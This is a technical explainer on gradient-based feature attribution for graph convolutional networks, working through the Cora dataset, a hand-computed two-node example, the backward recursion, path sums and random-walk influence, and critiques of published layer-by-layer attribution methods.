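# Gradient-based feature attribution for graph convolutional networks

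## Graph convolutional networks and what feature attribution asks

A graph convolutional network (GCN) is a neural network for data about linked items, such as papers that cite one another or people who know one another. It is most often used for node classification, in which each item is a node of a graph and the network assigns every node to a class. The input consists of the links and a list of numbers for each node, called its features. The network mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours and uses the result to compute a score for every class. Feature attribution tries to determine how much each feature contributed to the class the network chose. Gradient-based attribution does this using the derivative of the class score with respect to each feature, which measures how strongly the score responds to a small change in that feature.

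People usually use feature attribution to check whether a model relies on sensible features. *A Gradient-Based Explanation Method for Node Classification Using Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kim, Ryu and Lee, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts diabetes. It would be reassuring to find that the model relies heavily on weight and blood pressure rather than on the patient's name or address. The paper's method backtracks through a GCN layer by layer.

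### Cora

Most researchers on the subject test their methods on Cora, a collection of 2,708 machine-learning papers and the citations between them. *A Binary Classification Social Network Dataset for Graph Machine Learning* (2025) describes Cora as the most used dataset in the field, but fairly small and simple. Each paper is a node with 1,433 features, one per word in a fixed dictionary. A feature is 1 if the word occurs in the paper's title or abstract and 0 otherwise. The task is to classify each paper into one of seven research areas: theory, reinforcement learning, genetic algorithms, neural networks, probabilistic methods, case-based reasoning and rule learning.

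The node feature matrix X has a row for each node and a column for each feature. For Cora, it has 3,880,564 entries, nearly all of them zero. Télécom Paris, which hosts a copy of the data, counts 49,216 word uses, or about 18 per paper.

Published versions of the Cora graph differ in their number of links. Télécom Paris lists 5,429 directed citations. *TAGLAS* (2024), an atlas of graph datasets, gives 10,556 edges, which looks like 5,278 undirected links counted once in each direction. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a framework for evaluating explanations of graph networks, has only 4,224, perhaps because it also uses Cora for predicting missing links, a task that normally holds some links out. The link count is worth checking before comparing attribution scores across papers, since the links determine how the network mixes features.

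*Dimensional Reweighting Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) reports that 42.3% of the papers in Cora contain their own class label among their word features, and that 61.8% of the reinforcement-learning papers contain both "reinforcement" and "learning". For many papers, a word from the label is therefore an obvious candidate for the most influential word, though a trained network may not rely on it.

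### The layer rule

Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, gave the GCN its standard form. They represent the graph as an adjacency matrix, a square table with a 1 wherever two nodes share a link and a 0 elsewhere. They treat citations as having no direction, so the table is symmetric. They then put 1s on the diagonal, which links each node to itself so that its own features are combined with those of its neighbors.

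Next they rescale the table. Let dᵢ be the number of ones in row i, so that a paper with three links has dᵢ = 4. The normalised adjacency matrix Â has the entry

Âᵢⱼ = 1 / √(dᵢ dⱼ)

wherever i and j share a link, and 0 elsewhere. If the paper with dᵢ = 4 cites one with dⱼ = 9, the weight between them is 1/6, and the weight of the first paper on itself is 1/4. People call this averaging, though the weights in a row need not add up to 1. Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, also write out a variant with weights 1/dᵢ, which is a true average.

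One layer of the network then computes

H′ = ReLU(Â H W).

H is a table with one row per node, and for the first layer H is X. Multiplying by Â replaces each node's row with a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows. Multiplying by W, a matrix of learned weights, recombines the columns in the same way for every node. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Most of the difficulty in attribution comes from ReLU, because without it the network would be a single linear formula and a feature's effect would not depend on the other features.

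The last layer omits ReLU. A two-layer GCN is therefore

Z = Â ReLU(Â X W1) W2,

where Z has a row per node and a column per class. Its entries are the logits, the raw class scores. Softmax turns a node's logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σₖ exp(z_k).

The class with the largest logit also gets the largest probability, so softmax never changes which class wins.

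For Cora, Kipf and Welling used 16 hidden columns, so W1 is 1,433 × 16 and W2 is 16 × 7. They also rescaled each paper's row of X, so a word's value is a fraction that depends on how many other words the paper contains. They trained the network on the features of every paper but the labels of only 20 papers per class (140 in all). The network correctly classified 81.5% of 1,000 test papers, against 55.1% for a comparable network that ignored the links. These are old figures on an easy dataset, but the gap matters for attribution because it means that much of the useful information about a paper is in other papers.

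Kipf and Welling also ran the network without the self-connections, and accuracy fell only to 80.5%. A paper's own words can still enter the calculation in that version, because a two-layer network can pass them to a neighbour and back, so the small drop doesn't show that they hardly matter.

### A network small enough to do by hand

The smallest useful example has two nodes, u and v, with a link between them, two features and two classes, A and B. With self-connections, both nodes have d = 2, so every entry of Â is 1/2 (and the two versions of the weights agree). The other numbers are:

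| Matrix | First row | Second row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X (rows: u, v) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| W1 | (2, −1) | (1, 3) |
| W2 (columns: A, B) | (1, 0) | (−1, 6) |

There are no biases, meaning no constants added in either layer.

The forward pass, the calculation from input to output, goes as follows.

1. Multiplying X by Â averages the two rows, which gives (0.5, 0.5) at both nodes.
2. Multiplying by W1 gives 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 in the first column and 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 3 = 1 in the second.
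3. Both numbers are positive, so ReLU leaves them alone. The hidden values are (1.5, 1) at both nodes.
4. Averaging again changes nothing, because the two rows are already identical.
5. Multiplying by W2 gives 1.5 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0.5 for class A and 1.5 × 0 + 1 × 6 = 6 for class B.

Both nodes therefore have logits of 0.5 for A and 6 for B. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.004 and 0.996, and the network puts both nodes in class B.

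The two nodes in this network always have the same output because each output depends only on the average of the two feature rows. This is specific to a graph with two linked nodes. In a larger graph, the rows of Â differ, and so do the outputs.

### How far away a feature can matter

Deleting v's only active feature changes X_v to (0, 0) and the average row to (0.5, 0). Multiplying by W1 gives (1, −0.5), ReLU turns this into (1, 0), and the logits are 1 for A and 0 for B. Node u has switched from class B to class A without any change to its own features.

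Each layer moves information across one link, so a node's output in a network with L layers can depend only on nodes up to L steps away. A proposition in *Reachability is not enough* (Bianchi, 2026) states that if every route from input to output contains at most T operations that cross a link, a node's output is independent of every input more than T steps away. With Kipf and Welling's two layers, a paper's predicted class can depend on words in the papers it cites and in the papers those cite. Kim and colleagues used three layers, so their network can draw on nodes up to three steps away.

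As Bianchi's title suggests, the limit only identifies features that cannot affect the output. A feature within reach may still have little or no effect, because training gave it a tiny weight or because ReLU blocked its contribution. Very deep GCNs are rare on this kind of data. Kipf and Welling got their best results with two or three layers and found that training could become difficult beyond seven unless they added shortcuts between layers.

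### Slopes, gradients and Jacobians

The derivative of a function at a point is its slope, the rate at which the output changes as the input changes slightly. The slope can be used to estimate the function's value at other points, very accurately nearby but sometimes very poorly further away. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) uses the example f(x) = x² − 1.5x. At x = 0.5, the function and its slope both equal −0.5. Following the slope to x = 0.51 gives an estimate of −0.5050, close to the true value of −0.5049. Following it to x = 2 gives −1.25, but the true value is 1.

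A function with several inputs has a slope for each one, measured by varying that input while holding the others fixed. These slopes are the partial derivatives, written ∂f/∂x for the input x, and the list of them is the gradient. *The Matrix Calculus You Need For Deep Learning* (Parr and Howard, 2018) uses the example f(x, y) = 3x²y, whose gradient is (6xy, 3x²). At x = 1, y = 1 the gradient is (6, 3), so near this point f changes twice as fast with x as with y.

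A function with several outputs has one gradient for each output, and stacking these gradients as rows gives the Jacobian. Parr and Howard's second function is g(x, y) = 2x + y⁸. Its gradient at the same point is (2, 8), so the Jacobian of f and g together has the rows (6, 3) and (2, 8).

The chain rule applies to functions that feed into one another, as the layers of a network do. Slopes multiply along each route from an input to the output, and if there are several routes, their products add up. For example, h = f − g rises by 1 for each unit of f and falls by 1 for each unit of g, so its slope in x is 1 × 6 + (−1) × 2 = 4, and its slope in y is 1 × 3 + (−1) × 8 = −5. In matrix form, this is the row (1, −1) times the Jacobian of f and g. For a network with many layers, one multiplies the Jacobians of all the layers.

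ReLU has a slope of 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, so it either passes a rate of change along or blocks it. Its slope is undefined at exactly zero, where the function has a corner, and Xu and colleagues use 0 there by convention.

### The question, stated precisely

For a trained network and its graph, let z be the logit of class c at a target node v. Feature attribution produces a table of the same shape as X, in which the entry for node i and feature j expresses the influence of Xᵢⱼ on z. The simplest gradient-based measure of this influence is the partial derivative ∂z/∂Xᵢⱼ, which a single backward pass computes for all entries. A positive value means that slightly increasing the feature would raise z, and a negative value means the increase would lower it.

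Using the logit instead of the probability substantially changes the size of the attribution scores. In the two-node network, class B already has a probability of 0.996, so raising its logit from 6 to 7 only lifts the probability to about 0.9985. A feature with a strong effect on the logit can therefore have almost no effect on the probability.

On Cora, each of the 18,956 combinations of paper and class has its own table of 3.9 million entries, though every row outside the network's reach is exactly zero. In the two-node network, the table has four entries. When v is the target, two are for v's own features and two are for u's.

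It helps to keep those two groups separate. Kim and colleagues set out to find which of a node's features most influence that same node's class, a natural question when the node is a paper. But an explanation restricted to u's own row cannot show that u's class depends on a feature of v.

Xu and colleagues measure the influence of one node on another by summing the absolute values of the entries in the Jacobian of the second node's output with respect to the first node's input features. Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of sum in *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* to calculate the average distance between a node and the nodes that influence it. Xu and colleagues proved a result for GCNs with true averaging in which every route through the ReLUs is equally likely to be open. In these networks, a node's expected share of the influence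 on a target node equals the probability that a random walk starting at the target and taking one step per layer ends at that node.

If a paper's only link is to a survey with nine links in total, the walk in a two-layer network ends at the paper itself with probability 0.3, at the survey with probability 0.3, and at one of the other eight papers with probability 0.4. On this account, those eight papers together have the largest share of the influence, though the target has no direct link to any of them. The assumption about ReLU is strong, but Xu and colleagues found that influence maps from trained GCNs looked much like the random walks. A total per node also doesn't show which words were responsible, so feature attribution needs the full table.

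Gradients are an awkward fit for Cora because they describe the effect of slight changes, while a Cora word is either present or absent. For discrete features, Bianchi swaps the input for another permitted value and records how much the output changes, instead of taking the derivative. The two-node network shows how the gradient can go wrong. As v's active feature falls from 1 towards 0, the second hidden value shrinks, reaching zero when the feature is at 1/3. Until then, the gradient at the original input predicts the logits exactly. Below 1/3, ReLU keeps the second hidden value at zero and the prediction fails, so the gradient gives the wrong effect for deleting the word.

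## The exact gradient from a node's class score to the input features

The backward pass computes a logit's gradient one layer at a time, from the logit back to the input. At each layer, it uses the logit's derivatives with respect to the layer's output to compute its derivatives with respect to the layer's input.

### The backward recursion

A layer computes H′ = ReLU(S), where S = Â H W. Let G be the matrix of derivatives of the target logit z with respect to the corresponding entries of H′. We want to use G to compute the derivatives of z with respect to H.

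The first step is to set G to zero wherever S is zero or negative, because ReLU blocks the derivative there. For the rest of the layer it helps to write out one entry of S, for node a and hidden column k:

S[a, k] = Σ Â[a, b] H[b, j] W[j, k], summed over all b and j.

A small increase in H[b, j] raises S[a, k] by Â[a, b] × W[j, k] times as much. But H[b, j] feeds into many entries of S, so the chain rule adds up the effects:

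∂z/∂H[b, j] = Σ Â[a, b] G[a, k] W[j, k], summed over all a and k.

In matrix form this is Âᵀ G Wᵀ, where ᵀ means transpose (swapping rows and columns). Multiplying by Wᵀ carries the derivatives from the layer's output columns back to its input columns, and multiplying by Âᵀ spreads each node's row over its neighbours. The whole procedure for class c at target node v is:

```
G = zeros, with a row per node and a column per class
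G[v, c] = 1
for layer = L down to 1:
    if layer < L:
        G = 0 wherever S[layer] <= 0
    G = G × transpose(W[layer])
    G = transpose(Â) × G
return G          # same shape as X
```

The 1 at the start is the derivative of the logit with respect to itself. The last layer has no mask because it has no ReLU.

*Reducing Communication in Graph Neural Network Training* (Tripathy, Yelick and Buluç, 2020) derives the same recursion for training. Training only needs derivatives with respect to the weights, so the paper stops at the gradient with respect to the first layer's S. Attribution needs one more step to get the gradient with respect to X. The paper's matrix formula is safer to copy than the entry-by-entry version above it, which leaves out the averaging weights.

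With Kipf and Welling's weights, Â is symmetric, so the transpose changes nothing. It matters when links have a direction, as *Scalable Graph Convolutional Network Training on Distributed-Memory Systems* (2022) points out. It also matters on an undirected graph if the network uses true averaging. Suppose a paper with d = 4 is linked to one with d = 9. When the forward pass computes the first paper's average, it gives the second paper's features a weight of 1/4, so the backward pass from the first paper to the second must also use 1/4. Without the transpose, it would use 1/9.

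### The two-node network

For v's class B logit, G starts with a single 1 in v's row.

1. Multiplying by W2ᵀ turns v's row into column B of W2, which is (0, 6). The row for u is still zero.
2. Spreading with Âᵀ gives half of this to each node, so both rows are (0, 3).
3. The values before ReLU were 1.5 and 1, both positive, so the mask removes nothing.
4. Multiplying by W1ᵀ gives 0 × 2 + 3 × (−1) = −3 for the first feature and 0 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 9 for the second.
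5. Spreading again changes nothing, because the rows are identical.

The gradient is therefore (−3, 9) for each node's features. For class A, the pass starts from column A of W2, which is (1, −1), and ends at (1.5, −1) for each node.

Direct calculation confirms these gradients. When v's second feature rises from 1 to 1.1, the class B logit rises from 6 to 6.9 and the class A logit falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Each change is 0.1 times the corresponding gradient.

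The 9 in u's row belongs to a feature that u doesn't have. This is normal, because the derivative describes how the class score would change if the feature increased slightly from zero. A Cora paper contains few of the dictionary's words, but its row of the gradient will usually have nonzero values for nearly all of them. The top words in a sorted raw gradient can therefore easily be ones that appear in none of the papers involved.

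### The shape of the result

The result has n rows and d columns, like X. At the start only the target's row is nonzero. Each multiplication by Âᵀ spreads nonzero values to the rows of nodes one link further away, so rows for nodes more than L steps from the target stay at zero. If a Cora paper has three links and each of those linked papers has three others, a two-layer network gives at most 13 nonzero rows out of 2,708.

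The last multiplication by W1ᵀ also restricts each row of 1,433 scores to a weighted sum of the 16 columns of W1, one for each hidden unit. Two words with the same weights in W1 therefore have equal scores at any given node, regardless of the rest of the network.

Kipf and Welling's division of each row by the paper's word count adds a complication, because the recursion gives derivatives with respect to the rescaled values. If a paper has s words and g is its row of the gradient, the derivative with respect to the original 0-or-1 entry for word k is

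(g[k] − the average of g over the paper's words) / s.

Adding a word to a paper reduces the weight of the words already there. A word with a positive score in the recursion's output can therefore have a negative derivative with respect to the original data if the paper's existing words have higher scores on average.

### Cost and automatic differentiation

Kipf and Welling report that the computation in a forward pass grows linearly with the number of links. Tripathy and colleagues note that the backward pass, like the forward pass, multiplies a sparse matrix by a dense one and multiplies two dense matrices. Explaining one logit therefore takes roughly as much computation as making a prediction.

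The order of the matrix multiplications affects the amount of computation but not the result. If we count 10,556 edges in Cora and add 2,708 self-connections, Â has 13,264 nonzero entries. Multiplying Â by a matrix with 16 columns then takes about 212,000 scalar multiplications. Multiplying by W1ᵀ first widens that matrix to 1,433 columns, which raises the number for the Â step to about 19 million. Skipping rows of zeros greatly reduces both numbers.

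Together, the gradients of all 18,956 logits on Cora would contain about 74 billion numbers. In *Over-Squashing in GNNs and Causal Inference of Rewiring Strategies*, Saber and Salehi-Abari (2025) write that computing a full Jacobian between all node features takes n²d² time and memory, which they call prohibitive.

In practice, libraries such as PyTorch compute this gradient by automatic differentiation, so the recursion doesn't have to be written by hand. They record every operation in the forward pass, then apply the derivative rule for each one in reverse order. Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019) used this method to explain graph networks in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* because the chain of operations can become complicated. For a GCN, the user marks X as requiring a gradient, runs the network, selects one logit and computes its gradient with respect to X.

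The score being differentiated has to be a single node's logit for one class. If the code sums the class B logits of u and v before computing the gradient, it returns (−6, 18) for each node, and the output doesn't show that two explanations have been added together.

### A sum over paths

The recursion can also be unrolled into a single formula. A path starts at feature j of node i, moves at each layer to a node that is linked to the current one (or stays put) and to some column of that layer's output, and ends at class c of node v. Let the nodes on the path be a₀ = i, a₁, …, a_L = v, and the columns be k₀ = j, k₁, …, k_L = c. The path's contribution is the product of

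- Â[a_l, a_(l−1)] for every layer l,
- W_l[k_(l−1), k_l] for every layer l, and
- 1 or 0 for each ReLU on the way, depending on whether it was open.

The derivative ∂z/∂X[i, j] is the sum of these products over all paths.

In the two-node network, four paths lead from v's second feature to v's class B logit. Each passes through u or v in the middle and uses one of the two hidden columns. The first hidden column has a weight of 0 for class B, so its two paths contribute nothing. Each path through the second contributes 1/2 × 1/2 × 3 × 6 = 4.5, so the total is 9.

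A gradient can be small even when individual paths contribute a lot, because contributions of opposite sign cancel. For class A, the four paths from the same feature contribute 0.25, 0.25, −0.75 and −0.75, which sum to −1, while their absolute values sum to 2. A closed ReLU can only remove paths, so the sum of absolute values with every ReLU open is an upper bound on the absolute value of the derivative. *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks* (2023) uses similar bounds to study how quickly influence fades with distance.

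Xie and Lu (2019), in *Interpreting and Understanding Graph Convolutional Neural Network using Gradient-based Attribution Method*, write the derivative of a general network as a sum over paths too. They then claim that existing gradient methods, applied to a GCN, only follow the path that stays at the target node in every layer, and miss paths that go out to a neighbour and return. Their own method lists all the active paths in order to include the missing ones. The claim is true of a calculation that multiplies derivatives along the target node alone. In the example this would give (−1.5, 4.5) for v, half the correct answer. But an ordinary backward pass already includes every path, without listing any of them. (The layer-product score of Kim, Ryu and Lee, which also stays at one node, is not the full path sum either.)

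*Graph Reconstruction from Differentially Private GNN Explanations* (2026) makes a similar mistake. It describes the gradient for a node's own features as depending only on the first-layer weights and those features, not on message-passing from neighbours. The two-node network is a counterexample. If u's first feature rises from 1 to 4 and v's features stay the same, the average row becomes (2, 0.5). The second hidden value before ReLU becomes −0.5, where ReLU's derivative is 0. The gradient of v's class B logit with respect to v's own features therefore changes from (−3, 9) to (0, 0). The paper differentiates the loss rather than a logit, but the loss gradient is a combination of logit gradients and depends on the neighbours in the same way. The paper uses the supposed independence to explain why gradients leak little about a graph's links, so I would not rely on that explanation.

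Weighted sums have the advantage of passing some gradient to every neighbour. Some graph networks instead take the largest value among the neighbours, so only the neighbour with that value receives any gradient. Baldassarre and Azizpour saw this problem in a toy model of infection, in which a person falls ill after contact with someone sick. If two sick neighbours could each account for an infection, the explanation may show only one of them.

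### Random walks and node totals

Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues also uses the path sum. It shows that in a k-layer GCN, each node's expected share of the influence on a node x equals the probability that a k-step random walk from x ends at that node. With true averaging, Â[a, b] = 1/dₐ. The theorem assumes that every path through the ReLUs is open with the same probability ρ.

The proof replaces the 1s and 0s for the ReLUs with their expected value, ρ. The rest of each product splits into a factor that depends only on the nodes and a factor that depends only on the columns. Summed over all routes from x to y, the node factors equal the probability that the walk ends at y. The column factors sum to an entry of the product of the weight matrices, and this entry is the same for every y. Dividing by the total over all nodes therefore cancels both ρ and the weights.

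*Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (2021) spells out the assumption by replacing each ReLU with a coin flip that lets the value through with probability γ, regardless of the input. A path through L ReLUs is therefore open with probability γ^L. Paths that share a ReLU are not independent, but calculating the expected value of their sum requires only the probability for each path.

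The weakest assumption is that ReLUs open at random, like coin flips, with every path equally likely to be open. In a trained network, whether a ReLU opens depends on the features at that node and its neighbours, and paths through a useful hidden column may be open far more often than others. *On the Initialization of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) tested related assumptions on three-layer GCNs for Cora and other datasets, and reports average correlations between weight paths of at most 0.1. Those networks were untrained, though, and low correlation doesn't show that paths are equally likely to be open.

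If the assumption holds even roughly, the sum of a node's row mostly measures how the node is connected to the target and depends little on the node's words. This is because every row of the expected gradient has the same pattern of feature scores, multiplied by that node's walk probability. A neighbour may therefore have a large total because it is easy to reach. Nodes whose totals differ a lot from their walk probability are more informative, since the features and the ReLUs must be responsible for the difference.

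The walk also depends on how the network weights its links. Return to the paper whose only link is to a survey, and suppose the survey's other eight papers have no further links. With every path equally likely to be open, the shares of influence in a two-layer network are:

| Weights | The paper itself | The survey | The other eight papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True averaging (1/dᵢ) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
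| Kipf and Welling (1/√(dᵢdⱼ)) | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Plain sums (every weight 1) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

Xu and colleagues say that switching to Kipf and Welling's weights makes only a small difference, especially when the two nodes have similar numbers of links. Here the numbers are not similar, and the survey's share falls by almost half. In general, the switch multiplies each node's walk probability by √(d of the target / d of the node) before rescaling, so hubs lose influence. The last row follows the formula that Saber and Salehi-Abari use, which counts walks. They prove it for networks without ReLU and use it as an approximation for networks with ReLU, where they acknowledge it is not exact.

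Xu and colleagues describe influence as a sum of the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries, but their formula adds the entries with their signs. For u's influence on v's two logits in the two-node network, the entries are 1.5, −1, −3 and 9, so the signed sum is 6.5 and the absolute sum is 14.5. The signed sum can be zero even for a node with a large influence, if positive and negative entries cancel.

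The theorem holds for signed sums, as long as the total isn't zero, or for absolute values taken after averaging over the coin flips. It does not hold in general for the average of the absolute values, which is the natural reading of the definition. Consider a feature that acts through two hidden columns with weight products of 1 and −1, and let each ReLU be open half the time. If a single route with walk probability w connects the node to the target, the expected absolute derivative is w/2. If two routes through different neighbours connect them, each with probability w/2, the total walk probability is still w, but the expected absolute derivative falls to 3w/8 because more terms can cancel. Bamberger and colleagues write absolute values throughout, which avoids the ambiguity but also means that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to their measure.

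### Logit or probability

Instead of the logit, one can differentiate the probability that softmax produces. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, compare the two choices. The derivative of softmax is

∂p_c/∂z_c = p_c (1 − p_c), and ∂p_c/∂z_k = −p_c p_k for any other class k.

Applying the chain rule for an input feature x gives

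∂p_c/∂x = p_c (∂z_c/∂x − Σₖ pₖ ∂zₖ/∂x).

A feature therefore raises the probability of a class only if it raises that class's logit by more than the probability-weighted average increase across all classes. *ECSEL* (2026), which proposes a classifier built from explicit equations, derives the same condition for proportional changes in a feature.

With two classes, the formula reduces to p_A p_B (∂z_B/∂x − ∂z_A/∂x). In the two-node network, the difference between the logit gradients is (−3, 9) − (1.5, −1) = (−4.5, 10). The probabilities are about 0.996 and 0.004, and their product is about 0.00405, so the gradient of the class B probability is about (−0.018, 0.041). If the classes were equally likely, the product would be 0.25 and the same logit gradients would give (−1.125, 2.5), which is about 60 times as large.

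The shrinking applies the same factor to every feature, so it doesn't change their ranking within this one prediction. It matters when comparing nodes, because papers the network classifies with high confidence would contribute almost nothing to an average over many papers.

It also makes the gradient a poor guide to larger changes. The slope predicts that deleting v's active feature will lower the class B probability by about 0.04, but the probability falls from 0.996 to 0.27. The logit gradient is also inaccurate for this deletion, for the reason given earlier, but it correctly predicts that the network will switch to class A.

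For this reason most people differentiate the logit. *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifying data with missing parts, uses the predicted class's logit to avoid saturation, where softmax flattens at high confidence. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) gives a similar reason for language models. For graphs, *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) scores each atom of a molecule by the absolute gradient of the predicted class's logit, summed over the atom's features.

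### The trouble with a single logit

The main objection to using the logit as the class score comes from *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020). Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change any one logit's gradient to anything.

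In the two-node network, we can do this by subtracting 6 from both entries in the second row of W2, which changes (−1, 6) to (−7, 0). For every input, both logits fall by the same amount, so the new network gives exactly the same probabilities as the old one. But column B of W2 is now (0, 0), so the class B logit and its gradient are always zero. From its gradient, the old network appears to rely heavily on the second feature for class B, while the new one appears to rely on no features, even though their predictions are identical.

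Training may not determine the part of the logits that all classes share. Lerma and Lucas show that the derivative of the usual training loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target. These derivatives sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of any row of W2. The shared part of the logits therefore depends on row sums left over from the random starting weights. Kipf and Welling's optimiser, Adam, adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so the row sums can drift, but the loss still does not depend on them.

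Srinivas and Fleuret were puzzled that logit gradients nevertheless look sensible in practice. They hypothesize that the logits implicitly model how the data in each class are distributed, and that the gradients reflect this model. In experiments with image classifiers, training that brought the implicit model closer to the data made the gradients more structured and more explanatory, and training that pushed it away made them less so. If the hypothesis is right, a sensible-looking logit gradient may give information about the data without showing how the network distinguishes the classes.

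Lerma and Lucas generally favour the probability, partly because of the objection about shared shifts. They make an exception for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients, and suggest that probabilities are safer to use with methods such as integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path of inputs. They also tried the logarithm of the probability, and the results mostly looked the same. This is expected for a confident prediction, because the gradient of log p is the gradient of p, divided by p, and p is close to 1.

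Taking the difference between two logits avoids both problems. For class B against class A, the gradient is (−4.5, 10) in both the original and altered networks, and it doesn't shrink as the network becomes more confident. With more than two classes, one can subtract the average of all the logits from the chosen class's logit, as *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) does for language models when there is no obvious class to compare with. Another option is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), whose gradient is the chosen class's logit gradient minus the average of the other classes' logit gradients, weighted by their probabilities. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses the negative of this quantity to trace predictions back to training data, because the ordinary loss gradient vanishes at high confidence.

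The choice of what to subtract from the class logit slightly changes what the gradient measures. On Cora, the gradient of the "neural networks" logit minus the "genetic algorithms" logit picks out words that separate those two areas, so a word that raises both logits equally gets a score of zero. Subtracting the average logit over all seven areas instead would give that word a positive score if it raised those two logits more than the other five.

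## Layer-by-layer influence scores and how they depart from the gradient

Xie and Lu published a method that scores the inputs of a GCN one layer at a time, as did Kim and colleagues. Both methods use derivatives, but each combines the layers in its own way instead of running the backward pass from a logit to the input.

### The Node Attribution Method

Xie and Lu's Node Attribution Method gives one score to each node near the target. They score nodes rather than features because they consider a graph's features too numerous and sparse to be sensible units of explanation. This is debatable for Cora, where every feature is a word a reader can recognise.

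The method has three rules.

1. Within a layer, differentiate a node's output with respect to its mixed features, meaning the weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows. This gives the layer's weight matrix, with zeros for every hidden column that ReLU has closed.
2. To get a neighbour's contribution to that layer, multiply its feature values by these derivatives and add up the results.
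3. To cross several layers, multiply the contributions along each active path (one whose ReLUs are open), then add up the paths.

For a two-layer network, Xie and Lu list the paths by hand. The target's own features can stay at the target in both layers, or go out to a neighbour and come back. A neighbour's features can move to the target in either layer and stay in place in the other, or travel through a third node linked to both. Features from two links away must pass through a node in between.

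The formulas use the target's true class, so when the network misclassifies a paper, the method explains the score of a class the network did not predict.

The third rule can be read in two ways that give different scores. A node's contribution to a hidden layer is naturally a list with one number per hidden column. If the next layer's derivatives act on that list, the method gives each node's gradient multiplied by its feature values. In the two-node network, the scores for v's class B logit are then 9 for v and −3 for u, which add up to the logit of 6. But Xie and Lu describe the second rule as summing over dimensions to get a single contribution per node, and the third rule then multiplies those totals. With the averaging weights included (the printed formulas leave them out), v's features add a total of 2 to each node's hidden values, and u's add 0.5. Each node's hidden values contribute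 3 to the logit. There are two paths from each node to the logit, so v gets 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 and u gets 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3.

On the second reading, u appears to support class B, although its active feature lowers the class B logit. The error comes from adding up the hidden columns too early. Most of u's contribution goes to the first hidden column, which has a weight of zero for class B, but the total of 0.5 doesn't show this.

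### Whether ordinary gradients miss the neighbours

Xie and Lu justify their method by claiming that existing gradient methods have two faults when applied to a GCN. They say these methods miss paths that leave the target and return to it, but a backward pass does include those paths. They also say these methods can only score the target's own features, because a GCN program treats the nodes as separate samples in one batch.

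The second claim would be correct for a typical image network, where the output for one photograph in a batch does not depend on the pixels of another, so the gradient between them is zero. In a GCN, a node's output can also depend on other nodes' rows of X. With v as the target, a backward pass over the whole of X gave (−3, 9) for u's features with no special treatment of neighbours. A programmer would lose those scores only by computing the gradient with respect to v's row alone.

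The full gradient was not new to graph networks in 2019 either. In 2018, Xu and colleagues computed their Jacobian measure, which includes every path, for GCNs trained on Cora. *Bridging Semantics and Structure* (2026) uses the same sum over paths to analyse a method for predicting missing links. Pope, Kolouri and colleagues also adapted gradient saliency maps, which highlight the inputs with large gradients, to graph networks that classify molecules and scene graphs (whose nodes are the objects in an image). Their adaptation also weakens a milder claim by Kim and colleagues that most explanation methods for image networks are difficult to apply directly to graph networks.

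If one score per node is enough, it can be computed from the full gradient without listing paths. Bianchi uses the length of each node's row of the gradient, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For v's class B logit, this is √(9 + 81) ≈ 9.5 for both nodes. The number of paths multiplies with every layer, so listing them takes much more computation in larger networks. The backward pass avoids this by adding up the contributions of paths that meet at a node before continuing.

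### Deleting neighbours on Cora

Xie and Lu tested their method by removing a given percentage of each target's neighbours, either those with the highest contributions or a random selection, and measuring how accurately the GCN then classified the targets. On Cora, accuracy fell faster when they removed the neighbours with the highest contributions. They show this as a curve and give no numbers in the text. They call the difference significant but do not report a statistical test. They say they also ran the experiment on two other citation datasets, Citeseer and Pubmed, but they present a deletion curve only for Cora.

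The result suggests that the scores contain some information about which neighbours matter, but random deletion is a weak baseline. A neighbour with few links has a larger averaging weight, so deleting the neighbours with the fewest links might also beat random deletion. More importantly, Xie and Lu did not compare their method with an ordinary gradient, although they conclude that it is more efficient than "other attribution method". The experiment therefore provides no evidence that gradients miss anything.

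Deleting a neighbour also increases the remaining neighbours' weights if the program recomputes Â. A paper with three links has d = 4 and a weight of 1/4 on itself. If the paper loses a link, that weight rises to 1/3. Xie and Lu do not say whether they recomputed the weights.

### The layer-product score

Kim and colleagues score individual features, building on a 2022 conference paper by Kim and Lee whose method they describe as difficult to apply to general graphs. Their network has L graph convolutional layers, followed by a readout layer and a predictor that produces the class probabilities. The matrix of final results, R, has a row per node and a column per class.

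The method starts from the output. For each entry of the last hidden matrix H(L), equation 3 adds up the derivatives of every entry of R:

I(H(L)[i, j] | R) = the sum of all entries of ∂R/∂H(L)[i, j].

Equation 4 does the same for each earlier layer, including the input X = H(0):

I(H(l)[i, j] | H(l+1)) = the sum of all entries of ∂H(l+1)/∂H(l)[i, j].

Equation 5 then multiplies these sums:

I(X[i, j]) = I(X[i, j] | H(1)) × I(H(1)[i, j] | H(2)) × … × I(H(L)[i, j] | R).

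Every factor uses the same row i and column j. Equations 6 and 7 are versions of equations 3 and 4 that take averages instead of sums.

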